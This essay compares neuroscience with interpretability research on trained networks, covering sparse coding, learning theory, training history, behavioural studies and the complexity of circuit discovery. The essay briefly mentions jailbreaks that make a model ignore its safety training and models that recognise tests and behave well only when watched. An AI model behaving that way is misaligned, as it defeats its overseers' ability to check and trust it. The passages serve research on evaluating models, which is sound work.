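Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why simple cells in V1 have the receptive fields they do. They suggested that V1 represents each scene with as few active neurons as possible. Interpretability researchers later adopted the mathematics of this idea.

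A tutorial by Olshausen compares sparse codes with two alternatives. If 100 neurons each stand for one thing, like grandmother cells, they are easy to read but can represent only 100 things. If any combination of neurons can be active, they can represent 2¹⁰⁰ messages, but these are hard to read. A sparse code lies in between. With exactly three neurons active at a time, 100 neurons can represent 161,700 messages, each with only three parts.

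To find such a code, the computer describes every image patch as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, each multiplied by an amount a. It adjusts the amounts and the patterns to keep this cost low:

cost = (squared difference between the patch and the sum) + λ × (total size of the amounts)

The constant λ sets how strongly the code favours sparseness. For example, a dictionary might contain the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length about 1. The first two reproduce a two-pixel patch with brightness (3, 3) in amounts of 3 and 3, a total of 6. The third reproduces it alone in an amount of about 4.2. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the smaller total, so the code uses it. If neighbouring pixels are usually alike, the third pattern will be worth including in the dictionary.

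When Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary on photographs of natural scenes, most of its patterns came to resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. These patterns each covered a small area and had stripes of a particular angle and width, although the algorithm was given no information about edges or neurons. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the idea to dictionaries with more patterns than the image patch has dimensions, just as a network in superposition has more features than units.

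The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that V1 uses a sparse code. Networks trained to classify images also learn filters with a preferred angle, even though their training doesn't reward sparseness. In *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen later proposed that the cortex infers what is in the world from ambiguous images, partly through sparse coding and feedback between areas. The proposal is unconfirmed, but it would explain why models without feedback miss so much.

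A sparse autoencoder applies the same two-part objective to a network's activity instead of photographs. The main technical difference is speed. Sparse coding searches for the best amounts for each image, and the amount of each pattern depends on the amounts of the patterns that overlap it. An autoencoder estimates all the amounts in a single step, using weights it learned in training. A more important difference for interpretation is that Olshausen and Field could check their dictionary against decades of recordings from simple cells, while nobody has recordings of a language model's true features.

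Autoencoders also leave part of a network's activity unexplained. In tests on language models by Korznikov and colleagues, a good autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.85, which leaves 15% unexplained. Researchers who draw attribution graphs have to fill the equivalent gap with error nodes. The explained and unexplained shares are the reverse of those for V1 in 2005, but the two cases are hard to compare. A network's activity has no trial-to-trial noise, so the missing 15% is all part of what the network computed. Explained variance also gives more weight to common features. In the same researchers' test on artificial data with common and rare features, one autoencoder explained 0.71 of the variance but recovered only 9% of the planted features. Olshausen and Field multiplied two shares because a good score on the neurons people had studied did not show how well the rest were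 understood, and the same reasoning applies to features.

### A detector found first in a network

Ideas have mostly passed from neuroscience to artificial networks, but at least one has gone the other way. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described units in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other only coarse, smooth variation. They called these units high-low frequency detectors and suggested that they help find the edges of objects, since a photograph's background is often out of focus. Neuroscientists had no comparable standard cell type.

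*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later found something similar in mice. The study recorded thousands of V1 neurons while the mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, it used the networks to generate pictures that should all excite the neuron strongly while differing from one another as much as possible. It then showed these pictures to the mice and recorded the same neurons to check the predictions.

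Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, while the texture in the other part could shift freely. In photographs that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to fall on an object boundary that separated finer detail from coarser detail.

This supports the claim that similar features form in different networks more strongly than another edge detector would, because the mouse researchers did not design their experiment around a textbook cell type. The two descriptions don't match exactly. Olah and colleagues defined their units by a difference in the fineness of detail, while the mouse neurons stand out because half of the receptive field tolerates shifts. The mouse researchers also used a convolutional network to find their pictures, which might favour patterns that such networks readily learn. Showing the pictures to living neurons guards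 against the worst case, a pattern that exists only in the network, because such a pattern would not have made the neurons fire.

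## Physics, development, evolution and behaviour as alternative models

Researchers who look for features and circuits take a trained network apart and ask what each piece does, as an anatomist would. Others prefer to look for simple laws that hold across many networks, follow a network as it develops during training, or start by carefully studying its behaviour.

### Simple laws

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), Olah observed that comparisons with physics encourage people to zoom out, while comparisons with biology suggest looking more closely at details. He thought the biological comparisons were underrated. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for zooming out, using thermodynamics as its example. The molecules in a gas move at random, yet a few quantities such as pressure and temperature describe the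 gas well. The essay contrasts this with the search for features, which adds auxiliary networks and millions of features to a model that was already too complicated to follow.

The essay's author would like to find something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. Such a theory might explain, for example, how training a model only to predict the next word can produce planning over hundreds of words. The attribution graph for Claude's couplet shows how the model planned one rhyme, but it doesn't explain why next-word training leads to planning at all.

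Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this sort is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it treats training as the movement of a network through the space of possible weights. It aims to predict overall statistics, such as a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The best-known regularity is that loss falls as a power law when researchers add data, computing power or weights. For data, the law has the form

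loss = c × (amount of data)^(−a)

If a were 0.1, every tenfold increase in data would multiply the loss by about 0.79. Researchers can measure the exponent a, but nobody can reliably predict it from the data and the design of the network.

Theorists have a better explanation for a second regularity. Picture the loss as a landscape in which training walks downhill. Along one direction, suppose the loss is ½ × s × x², where x is the distance from the bottom of a valley and s is how sharply the valley curves. The slope is s × x, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs) × x. With a learning rate of 0.1:

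| Curvature s | Each step multiplies x by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | The network jumps across the valley but ends up closer to the bottom |
| 20 | −1 | It jumps back and forth without getting closer |
| 25 | −1.5 | It moves further away with every jump |

The boundary is at a curvature of s = 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Here it is 20. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on small photographs and tracked the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. The curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value, whichever learning rate they used. Training did not diverge because the loss surface isn't a perfect parabola, and the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions.

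Interpretability has few predictions this precise. But the prediction holds for training in which every step uses the whole training set, and theorists have not fully extended it to the methods used to train large language models. They also can't yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises, except in simplified networks.

A result closer to interpretability is that a network can learn a task while its weights hardly change. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights changed a great deal and gathered around the directions that the three units used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". A researcher who looked for learned features in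 the lazy network would find mostly the random structure it had before training.

### Averages and rare failures

A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that dangerous behaviour may lie in the details that a physicist averages away. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a theory that reduces millions of weights to one number can't be used to detect the problem. Averaging over prompts can hide failures too. If scores run from 0 to 1, a failure on one prompt in a million changes the average by at most 0.000001. The commenter added that a quantity is useful for safety only if people can steer it easily and predictably.

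The essay's author largely conceded the point, replying that the messy details were fascinating and asking only for more recognition of other approaches. A general law could still help with rare failures by showing which kinds of training make them more common, but someone would have to look for the actual failures.

Simon and colleagues explicitly call for a similar division of labour, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They accept that equations about training are too low-level to settle questions of meaning by themselves, and point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in photographs.

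Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists could test assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, for instance that features are directions, that circuits occupy a limited part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Theorists could also try to give "feature" a precise definition, which Elhage and colleagues admitted they did not have. In return, interpretability researchers discover things for theorists to explain. The plan is reasonable, but theorists have yet to provide most of this help, and Simon and colleagues list the definition of a feature among their open problems.

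### Training history

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, says that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she argues that most of her colleagues study how a finished model works but neglect why it works that way.

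Saphra's main example is the selective unit, such as a unit in an image classifier that responds only to cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop selective units from forming, the network performed better, even though such units can seem necessary. She suggests that selectivity may be vestigial, a trait that developed early and that the finished network doesn't need.

If a network prevented from forming selective units still does well, the task doesn't require them. But a network that has already formed them might still depend on them, which ablation can test. Similarly, the finches' song at first depended on a brain region that the birds later managed without.

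A model's training history can also help show what a part of it does. Saphra describes a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. Immediately after one kind of internal structure developed, the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. A single underlying change could have produced both, so Saphra also compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. If runs with more of a given structure also generalise differently, a link between that structure and generalisation is more believable than one inferred from a single model.

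Olah's 2021 note contains a more speculative idea about why some parts of a network survive training. If two circuits compute nearly the same feature, the better one removes most of the error that the other could have corrected. Training then reinforces the weaker circuit less and less, and its units end up doing something else. Olah compared this to species competing for a niche. This process can't always eliminate the weaker circuit, though, since self-repair suggests that language models keep some redundant components.

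A network's answer depends only on its weights and its input. Two networks with identical weights would give the same answers to every prompt, even if their training had been very different. So a complete account of how a network works need not mention its training, contrary to the claim that nothing makes sense without history. History is still useful as evidence, because nobody can work out that account from the weights of a large model, and it is essential for predicting what more training would do. But the history is hard to get because, according to Saphra, companies rarely share copies of a model from partway through training, and researchers can hardly ever examine more than one training run of a large model.

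### Embryology

*Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) tracked a language model called ALBERT as it trained from random starting weights. The model learned to predict different parts of speech at different speeds. Its knowledge of language and of the world did not generally improve as training went on, so the finished model was not necessarily more knowledgeable than earlier versions.

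Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) took the comparison further in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Embryologists measure which genes are active in each cell and plot the cells so that similar ones lie close together. Wang and colleagues plotted tokens in the same way, using a tiny model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads that they trained for 50,000 steps.

For every token in its context, they measured how much each head helped to predict it. They nudged the weights of the head at random, making very harmful nudges unlikely, and calculated:

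susceptibility = −covariance(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

Suppose three nudges raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2, and raise the loss on one token, relative to the overall loss, by the same amounts. The covariance is (0 + 1 + 4)/3 − 1 × 1 = 0.67, so the susceptibility is −0.67. A negative value means that damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most, which suggests the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests the head makes the prediction worse.

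This gives 16 numbers per token, which the researchers reduced to a flat picture with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They called the result a "rainbow serpent":

| Training step | The picture |
|---|---|
| 900 | Long and thin, with all kinds of token mixed together |
| 9,000 | A cluster of spaces has split off from the body |
| 17,500 | The body is thicker, and repeated phrases have separated from other tokens |
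| 49,900 | The spaces form a "fin" attached to the body |

The thickening came from the induction circuit, which researchers already knew about. When a text contains "the cat" and later "the", this circuit helps the model predict "cat" again. As the circuit formed, between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the variance among such repeated phrases explained by the second-largest direction of variation in the data rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

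The fin, which was new, contains spaces that follow other spaces. Those further out tend to have more spaces before them, so the model seems to have learned to count spaces. Wang and colleagues don't have a full explanation of how it does this.

Four training runs of the model from different starting points produced similar pictures, even though different heads did the same jobs. Different lobsters may likewise produce the same stomach rhythm with different neural connections. This is evidence that some regularities appear in the whole system and not in its individual parts.

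The picture is hard to interpret. The serpent is long because a single direction, roughly whether the heads as a whole help or hinder a token, explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and still explained 95.19% at the end. UMAP can distort distances, though the cluster of spaces stayed separate when the researchers changed one of its main settings. They also think the fin is probably so prominent because their software leaves many spaces as separate tokens when it splits text. Nobody knows whether the approach would reveal anything in a large model. As in embryology, recording when a structure appears does not explain how it works, and the researchers suggest a mechanistic study of the fin as the next step.

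### Behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues, who criticised the study of the 6502 chip for having almost no behaviour to explain, think neuroscientists should usually study what an animal does before studying its neurons. They conclude that "behavioral work provides understanding, whereas neural interventions test causality". One reason is that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so knowing one circuit may not reveal what they all have in common.

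Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply the argument to language models and retell two of its examples. In the first, Krakauer's group suspects that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The second concerns a fish that senses objects with its own electric field. When two such fish meet, each changes its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers had mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching fish hunt, they realised that prey disturb only a small part of the field. They then tried local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

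Friedman and Duede criticise the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model. Suppose a probe can classify statements as true or false from a model's activity. The model might believe a statement classified as true, or it might only accept it for the task at hand, as a defence lawyer accepts that a client is innocent. People distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation, since a belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes, while acceptance depends on the stakes. A probe that has learned only to separate true from false sentences can't make this distinction.

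Friedman and Duede raise a similar doubt about planning. When Claude wrote a couplet, features for an alternative rhyme were active alongside those for the chosen one. A philosopher might take this to mean that the model was not committed to its plan in the way people are committed to their intentions. The alternative could also be like the backup plan people keep in mind, which affects how they carry out their first plan. Friedman and Duede think that looking at the features in isolation won't settle which description is better.

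Instead they propose to vary the model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and to record what changes. They cite a 2025 experiment, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, which did this in three stages:

1. The researchers asked a model for its view on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave it a related choice, such as which utensils to use.
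2. The model debated the question, faced attempts to persuade it, or simply read about the subject.
3. The researchers asked again and offered the same kind of choice.

Both the stated views and the choices shifted. Friedman and Duede call the shifts significant but give no figures. The experiment is useful to anyone deploying a model for long conversations, and running it didn't require a view on whether models have beliefs.

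They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail if the claim about it were false. A model that lacked the ability being tested and could only guess among four answers would get ten questions in a row right about once in a million attempts (0.25¹⁰). Passing would be strong evidence that the model had learned something relevant, though it might still have memorised the answers.

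Claims about safety are much harder to test severely. A safe model would pass a behavioural test, but so would a model that recognises the test and behaves well only while someone is watching. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural studies need to allow for this, but they don't say how. They also accept that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Researchers can't try every setting, so they still have a good reason to study a model's internals.

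### Where the approaches compete

Many of these disagreements disappear when people state the question precisely. For example, if a unit responds only to cats, an anatomist can find out which weights make it respond and what ablating it does. Saphra can ask whether the network would have performed better if the unit had never formed. A theorist can ask whether the training was of the kind that makes units specialise, and a behavioural researcher can find the cat pictures that the network gets wrong. All four could be right, even if performance falls when the unit is ablated but improves when training prevents it from forming.

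Simon and colleagues describe physics, biology and psychology as three levels at which to study a network, and compare them loosely to Marr's levels. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a law of training describes how a network came to use its algorithm, not the hardware that runs it. Such a law is closer to the level of learning that Poggio added to Marr's list.

The approaches do give competing accounts of what a network's parts are. Interpretability researchers usually hope that a small set of connected parts carries out each computation, but the spacing fin doesn't obviously belong to a few heads, and the serpent's long axis involves all of them. Wang and colleagues group parts that respond together to changes, as geneticists group genes, and they expect their method to complement the study of circuits. But if much of what matters in a large model is spread across many parts in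 this way, a diagram of a few features will leave out most of it. Only work on larger models can show how common such structures are.

They also differ on where to begin. Krakauer and colleagues are right that an experimenter needs some idea of what a system does, and the better interpretability studies already start with one, to a small extent. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues started with something the model could do and two accounts of how it might do it. They lacked the range of situations that Friedman and Duede ask for, since one graph covers one prompt. But they could not have learned from reading the couplet that Claude had the rhyme ready so early.

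The model of the fly's visual system is the best evidence against choosing only one approach. To get its predictions right, the researchers needed the fly's wiring, a behavioural task to train the model on, and a recording from a real fly to rule out incorrect versions of the model.

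## Where trained networks are easier to study than brains, and where they are not

Researchers can do things to a trained network that no neuroscientist can do to a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah wrote that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and gave six reasons:

- Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like.
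- They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring.
- Many units share the same weights, so there are fewer different units to study.
- Researchers can build an input from scratch to find out what activates a unit.
- They can silence, activate or edit any part.
- People in different laboratories can study exactly the same network.

Another advantage he mentioned is that nobody studying networks has to weigh an experiment's value against an animal's suffering, though he thought people should consider whether networks might one day deserve moral concern too.

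Most of his examples came from image classifiers, above all InceptionV1. The six advantages carry over to large language models unevenly.

### Recordings and weights

Recording a network's activity is still easy. Suppose a language model has 100 layers, with 10,000 numbers per token in each layer. That makes a million numbers per token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each, so the recordings for a million tokens, about as much text as several long novels, fill 2 terabytes. The recordings contain no noise, and a researcher who forgot to measure something can run the same text through the same model again. Nobody can store the activity for trillions of tokens, so researchers work with samples and may miss features that are rarely active, but this is a small problem compared with the limits on recording in neuroscience.

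The weights are harder to use in a transformer than in InceptionV1, where a curve unit gets its input from the layer before. In a transformer, a unit can directly affect units in any later layer through the residual stream. To find the direct connection between two units, researchers multiply what one writes into the stream by what the other reads from it, number by number, and add up the results. If one unit writes (1, 0, 2) and the other reads with weights (3, 5, −1), the connection is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. A model with 100 layers of 40,000 units each has about 8 trillion pairs of units in different layers.

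Connections between tokens also depend on the prompt, because the model calculates which earlier tokens each attention head draws on as it runs. The weights contain the rule for this calculation, but a researcher generally has to run the model on the prompt to see the result. Olah later compared the weights, which people have in full but still need to decode, to a compiled program.

### What remains of weight-tying

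Olah thought people underrated weight-tying, which forces many units to have the same weights. Suppose a layer of an image classifier has 64 kinds of unit, each copied to 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions in the picture. A researcher needs to understand only 64 of the layer's 802,816 units. By Olah's count, human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1, defined very broadly, has about 1,000 different units. At an hour per unit, one person could study all 1,000 in six months.

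Transformers also tie their weights, but across tokens. Each unit has a copy at every token, so a researcher who works out how it responds to its input at one token knows how it responds at all the others, even in a prompt with 100,000 tokens. But layers generally don't share weights, and a large model has far more than 1,000 different parts. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku. If each feature took an hour to study, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 15,000 years to study them all.

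The saving remains, but it no longer leaves few enough features for people to study by hand. The comparison is loose because the researchers chose the number of features and V1 is only one area of the brain. Researchers now use language models to write most of the descriptions, which makes the work feasible but less reliable, as the high scores for features in random networks showed.

### Building inputs and editing parts

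A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. To find out which, researchers use feature visualisation: they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the picture to make the unit more active. If the result is a complete head with the eyes and ears in place, the unit probably detects heads. Olah argues that everything in the picture is there because it made the unit more active, though he adds that the picture also depends on regularisation, the extra rules researchers use to keep it from turning into noise.

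Searching for inputs that activate a feature is difficult with text. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move the word "cat" slightly closer to "dog". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. Researchers can use shortcuts to search these texts, but they mostly label features by reading real passages that activate them. That brings back the problem Olah wanted to avoid, because a feature that is active in passages about Texas might respond to the state or to something else those passages share.

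Vision neuroscientists now have a version of this tool. They fit a network to a neuron's responses, then optimise pictures to excite the network. In 2021 Olah doubted that this could show cause and effect in the same way, because a picture might contain details that excite the network but make no difference to the neuron. The mouse researchers partly answered this doubt by showing their pictures to the original neurons and confirming that the pictures excited them. This did not show that every detail in the pictures was necessary.

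The claim that networks are easier to intervene on than brains has held up better. Olah's examples included ablating units in an image generator to remove trees or windows from its pictures, and ablating features in a game-playing network so that it no longer detected one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light, but they can't rewrite a chosen synapse. Researchers can do both in a language model, and the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" shows what they can learn this way. However, self-repair can still hide the effect of an ablation.

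### A shared specimen

Researchers in different places can study the same units of a trained network. Olah and his collaborators all knew, for example, that unit 4c:447 in the standard copy of InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah could recognise some units by eye when a colleague elsewhere used them in an artwork. He described thousands of such units as "footholds" that make the rest of the network easier to explore. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a mouse can't send it to another laboratory, and usually loses access to it fairly soon.

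His contrast is too strong for small animals, since researchers can find the neuron RID in every worm. The contrast also assumes access to the weights. Anyone can study GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma or Llama, but only people with special access can look inside a closed model such as Claude. Everyone else has none of the six advantages and knows less about what happens inside the model than a neuroscientist can find out about a mouse's brain.

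Even researchers with access to a model have to start again when they move to a newer one. Anthropic's researchers published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and by July 2026 they were reporting experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can't simply reuse the older model's feature labels. To work with the same features, two groups need to share both the model and the sparse autoencoder, because autoencoders trained separately on the same model find partly different features.

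Findings about one model will stay useful longer if the next model contains similar parts. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that universality in vision networks extends even to the weights between features. If language models are alike to that extent, a researcher studying a new one will know what to look for, though not where to find it. Biologists also rely on shared parts when they study mice to learn about people. In the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Marc Coutanche argues against calling artificial networks "model organisms", partly because the term leaves out how much a shared evolutionary history explains. Two language models may have similar designs and training text, but neither similarity is as good a reason as common descent to expect the same parts.

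### Superposition and modularity

Superposition greatly weakens several of these advantages. Researchers can record, trace and ablate units exactly, but they mostly want to know about features, which they have to estimate. Brains present a similar difficulty, since neurons in the prefrontal cortex also respond to mixtures of things.

Brains are also easier to divide into regions. The visual cortex is at the back of the head in almost everyone, so a neuroscientist who places an electrode there has a good idea of what to test. In a language model, the same job can end up in different attention heads after different training runs, as Wang and colleagues found in their tiny model. Layers have a fixed order, which gives some guidance, but the design doesn't assign any layer to grammar or geography.

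*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, argues from a thought experiment that brains may be easier to interpret than networks of the same size. Aliens give researchers a collection of AI systems, each trained on different data, that nobody can copy or pause. The researchers may insert at most ten electrodes into each system, with 1960s technology. Neuroscientists studied brains under similar limits and made more progress than most people would expect. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later.

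The essay gives sparse wiring as one explanation. A human neuron receives input from roughly one in 9 million of the brain's neurons, whereas a unit in a typical artificial network receives input from every unit in the previous layer. If information about trees is spread over 100 units, a unit connected to all of them can combine it. A neuron with few inputs would do better if a single cell carried the information.

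Dropout is a training technique that switches off units at random. If 10% are off at any moment, a network that stores a concept in one unit loses it 10% of the time. If it stores the concept in three units, it loses all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1³), so training favours storing each concept in several units. But real neurons are unreliable too, so by the same reasoning brains should also keep several copies.

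The essay's author accepts that selective publication probably makes brain research look more successful than it is. A commenter distinguishes finding clues to what a system is doing from fully understanding how it works. The reward experiments found a very useful clue that let people change a rat's behaviour, but they did not explain the algorithm by which the rat learns.

### How many circuits are there to test?

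Even if a model's weights were public, its features were known and no newer model replaced it, researchers would still have to find its circuits. Complete data did not make the 6502 chip understandable, and thousands of explanations fitted the tiny XOR network perfectly. The search also takes a lot of computation because a network has so many combinations of parts.

Consider a network that answers "yes" if unit A is active or if B and C both are, and suppose all three are active on some prompt. Ablating any one of them changes nothing. Researchers have to ablate A together with B or C to see an effect. Three units have only 2³ = 8 subsets, counting the empty one, so they can try every combination. Each extra unit doubles the number:

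| Units | Subsets | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About a million | 1 second |
| 40 | About a trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | About 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |

A better method might avoid trying them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined which questions such a method could answer. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated each unit as a separate part, and distinguished explaining a network's answer to one known input from explaining its answers to every possible input.

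| What the researcher wants to find | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of units that gives the same answer by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set whose ablation changes the answer | Hard | Hard |
| A small set that overlaps every set able to give the answer by itself | Hard | Hard |
| A set that gives the answer, plus one unit it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |

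"Hard" here means NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Checking an answer can still be quick. If someone proposes a small circuit for one input, they can run it and compare its output with the network's. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even the check may be impractical, which helps explain why circuits that pass tests on a chosen set of prompts sometimes fail on others.

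Adolfi and colleagues also found that looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 units out of 1,000, and testing them all would take 95 days at a million tests per second. Testing every set of 10 would take about 8 billion years. Shallow networks aren't easier in general either, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one.

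The question in the table's last row is easy to answer because researchers can start with the whole network and remove units one at a time until the answer changes. The units left just before the change still produce the original answer, and the last unit removed is essential to that set. With 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. Many automatic searches for circuits work in a similar way. In the example with A, B and C, a search that removes A first will end with B and C, because removing either of them then changes the answer. B and C are a real circuit, but the search will not reveal that A alone would have been enough.

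Some other questions are manageable. Researchers can quickly list the units that respond to every picture in one set and to none in another, which is how they would look for something like a grandmother cell. They can also check whether an answer survives every possible ablation within a group of 20 units, which takes about a million tests however large the rest of the network is.

### Worst cases and typical cases

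These proofs concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no efficient method works on every network, even if the networks where methods fail are contrived and most others are easy. If 100 units formed ten independent groups of ten, for example, researchers could search each group separately, with 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 tests instead of about 10³⁰. Training might produce this kind of structure, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

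Practical tools exist for hard problems too. Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the questions about a single input can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, but software developed over decades often solves it in practice. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, treats the search for a circuit in a language model as an optimisation problem. Such methods can find useful circuits but don't guarantee that they are the smallest.

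Adolfi and colleagues doubt that ordinary trained networks are easy cases. They note that existing search programs often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. This is some evidence of difficulty, but a better program might do well on the same networks. Their results also apply most directly to searches over single units. They are relevant to transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons, but a search over attention heads or larger components starts with fewer parts.

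In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already proved similar results for abstract models of biological circuits, so the difficulty isn't limited to artificial networks. They found that the task stays hard even if many of the practical obstacles to studying a brain disappear. Complete access to a network therefore makes each test easy to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests required in the worst case.

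### Neuroscience and machine learning trade places

In *Trading places*, published in The Transmitter in March 2026, the Harvard psychologist and neuroscientist Samuel Gershman uses such results to question how much the two fields can gain from each other's methods. He argues that neuroscientists increasingly want to predict, as machine learning researchers used to, while machine learning researchers increasingly look for causes. His examples include Brain-Score in neuroscience, which ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, and mechanistic interpretability in machine learning.

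Gershman thinks prediction can't replace explanation. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms by increasing dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to use the headaches to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve. But if the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away while the Parkinson's symptoms stay under control, so the prediction fails. A causal explanation identifies relationships that still hold under interventions like this, and finding them requires measuring and changing the parts of the system.

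He is nearly as doubtful about looking for circuits. Besides the complexity results, he cites experiments in which an intervention linked a function to the wrong part of a network. In others he cites, researchers changed a specific output by editing weights outside the part they had identified. Since neuroscientists draw similar conclusions from similar interventions, he sees these failures as a warning to them too.

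Gershman calls the complexity barriers "insurmountable", which is a stronger claim than the proofs support. Adolfi and colleagues say their results should not stop attempts to interpret networks, and they suggest pursuing the easier questions. Gershman's other examples are more immediately useful to experimenters because they concern mistakes that researchers can make when studying a network of any size and can often catch with a further intervention.

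Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, also worries that prediction can succeed without understanding. He compares the use of AI in neuroscience to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' movements without understanding them. In his view, scientists who fit a large model to the brain may end up unable to explain either the model or the brain.

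A network fitted to the retina is easier to study than the retina itself. A neuroscientist can record all of the network's units, read its weights and share it with anyone, and can then test the resulting ideas on real cells. This test is essential because a network can give the right response by the wrong mechanism, as may have happened with the response to an omitted flash.

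## What the precedents predict about time

Biologists and neuroscientists have had maps or models of some systems for decades, so their record may help estimate how long it might take to understand a trained network. The years in the table run to 2026 unless the work finished earlier.

| System | Parts | Starting point | Years since | What researchers can predict or explain | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
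| Genetic code | 64 codons | First codon, 1961 | 5 (finished in 1966) | What every codon stands for | Nothing in the codon table itself |
| Lobster stomach rhythm | 9–12 neurons | Simulated circuits, 2004 | 22 | Which simulated circuits produce the rhythm | Which settings an animal uses, given only its rhythm |
| Worm | 302 neurons | Wiring diagram, 1986 | 40 | Some of the effects of one neuron on another | How the whole system produces behaviour |
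| Minimal cell | 473 genes | Complete cell, 2016 | 10 | At least the general function of most genes | What 50–60 protein-coding genes do |
| Fly brain | 139,255 neurons | Connectome, 2024 | 2 | Most tested effects on feeding and drinking | What signals outside the synapses add |
| Retina | About 1 million ganglion cells | Centre-surround receptive fields, 1953 | 73 | Responses to familiar kinds of picture | Why there are so many cell types |
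| V1 | About 150 million neurons in humans | Recordings, 1950s | About 70 | 73% of the explainable variance in reliable mouse neurons | What the less reliable half of the neurons do |
| InceptionV1, early vision | About 1,000 different units | Circuits work, 2020 | 6 | The curve circuit, well enough to rebuild by hand | Many smaller weights, even in that circuit |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million features | Attribution graphs, 2025 | 1 | About a quarter of the prompts tried, in part | Most of what happens on other prompts |

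Reference-class forecasting means estimating how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, at first ignoring the details of its own plan. If most railway tunnels have opened years late, the planner of a new one should expect a delay even if nothing in the schedule looks wrong. Here the similar projects are the efforts to understand the seven biological systems. Researchers finished one in five years and have spent between 2 and 73 years on the other six without finishing, which suggests that a complete account of a large network is decades away.

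That estimate deserves little confidence because it rests on only seven cases, and people discuss two of them, the worm and the visual cortex, partly because they have been so hard. A list that included the nerve impulse, or how barn owls locate sounds, would look more encouraging. Researchers also hold the systems to different standards. Biologists considered the genetic code solved once they had filled in a table of 64 entries, but nobody would consider the worm solved just because all 302 of its neurons have been named.

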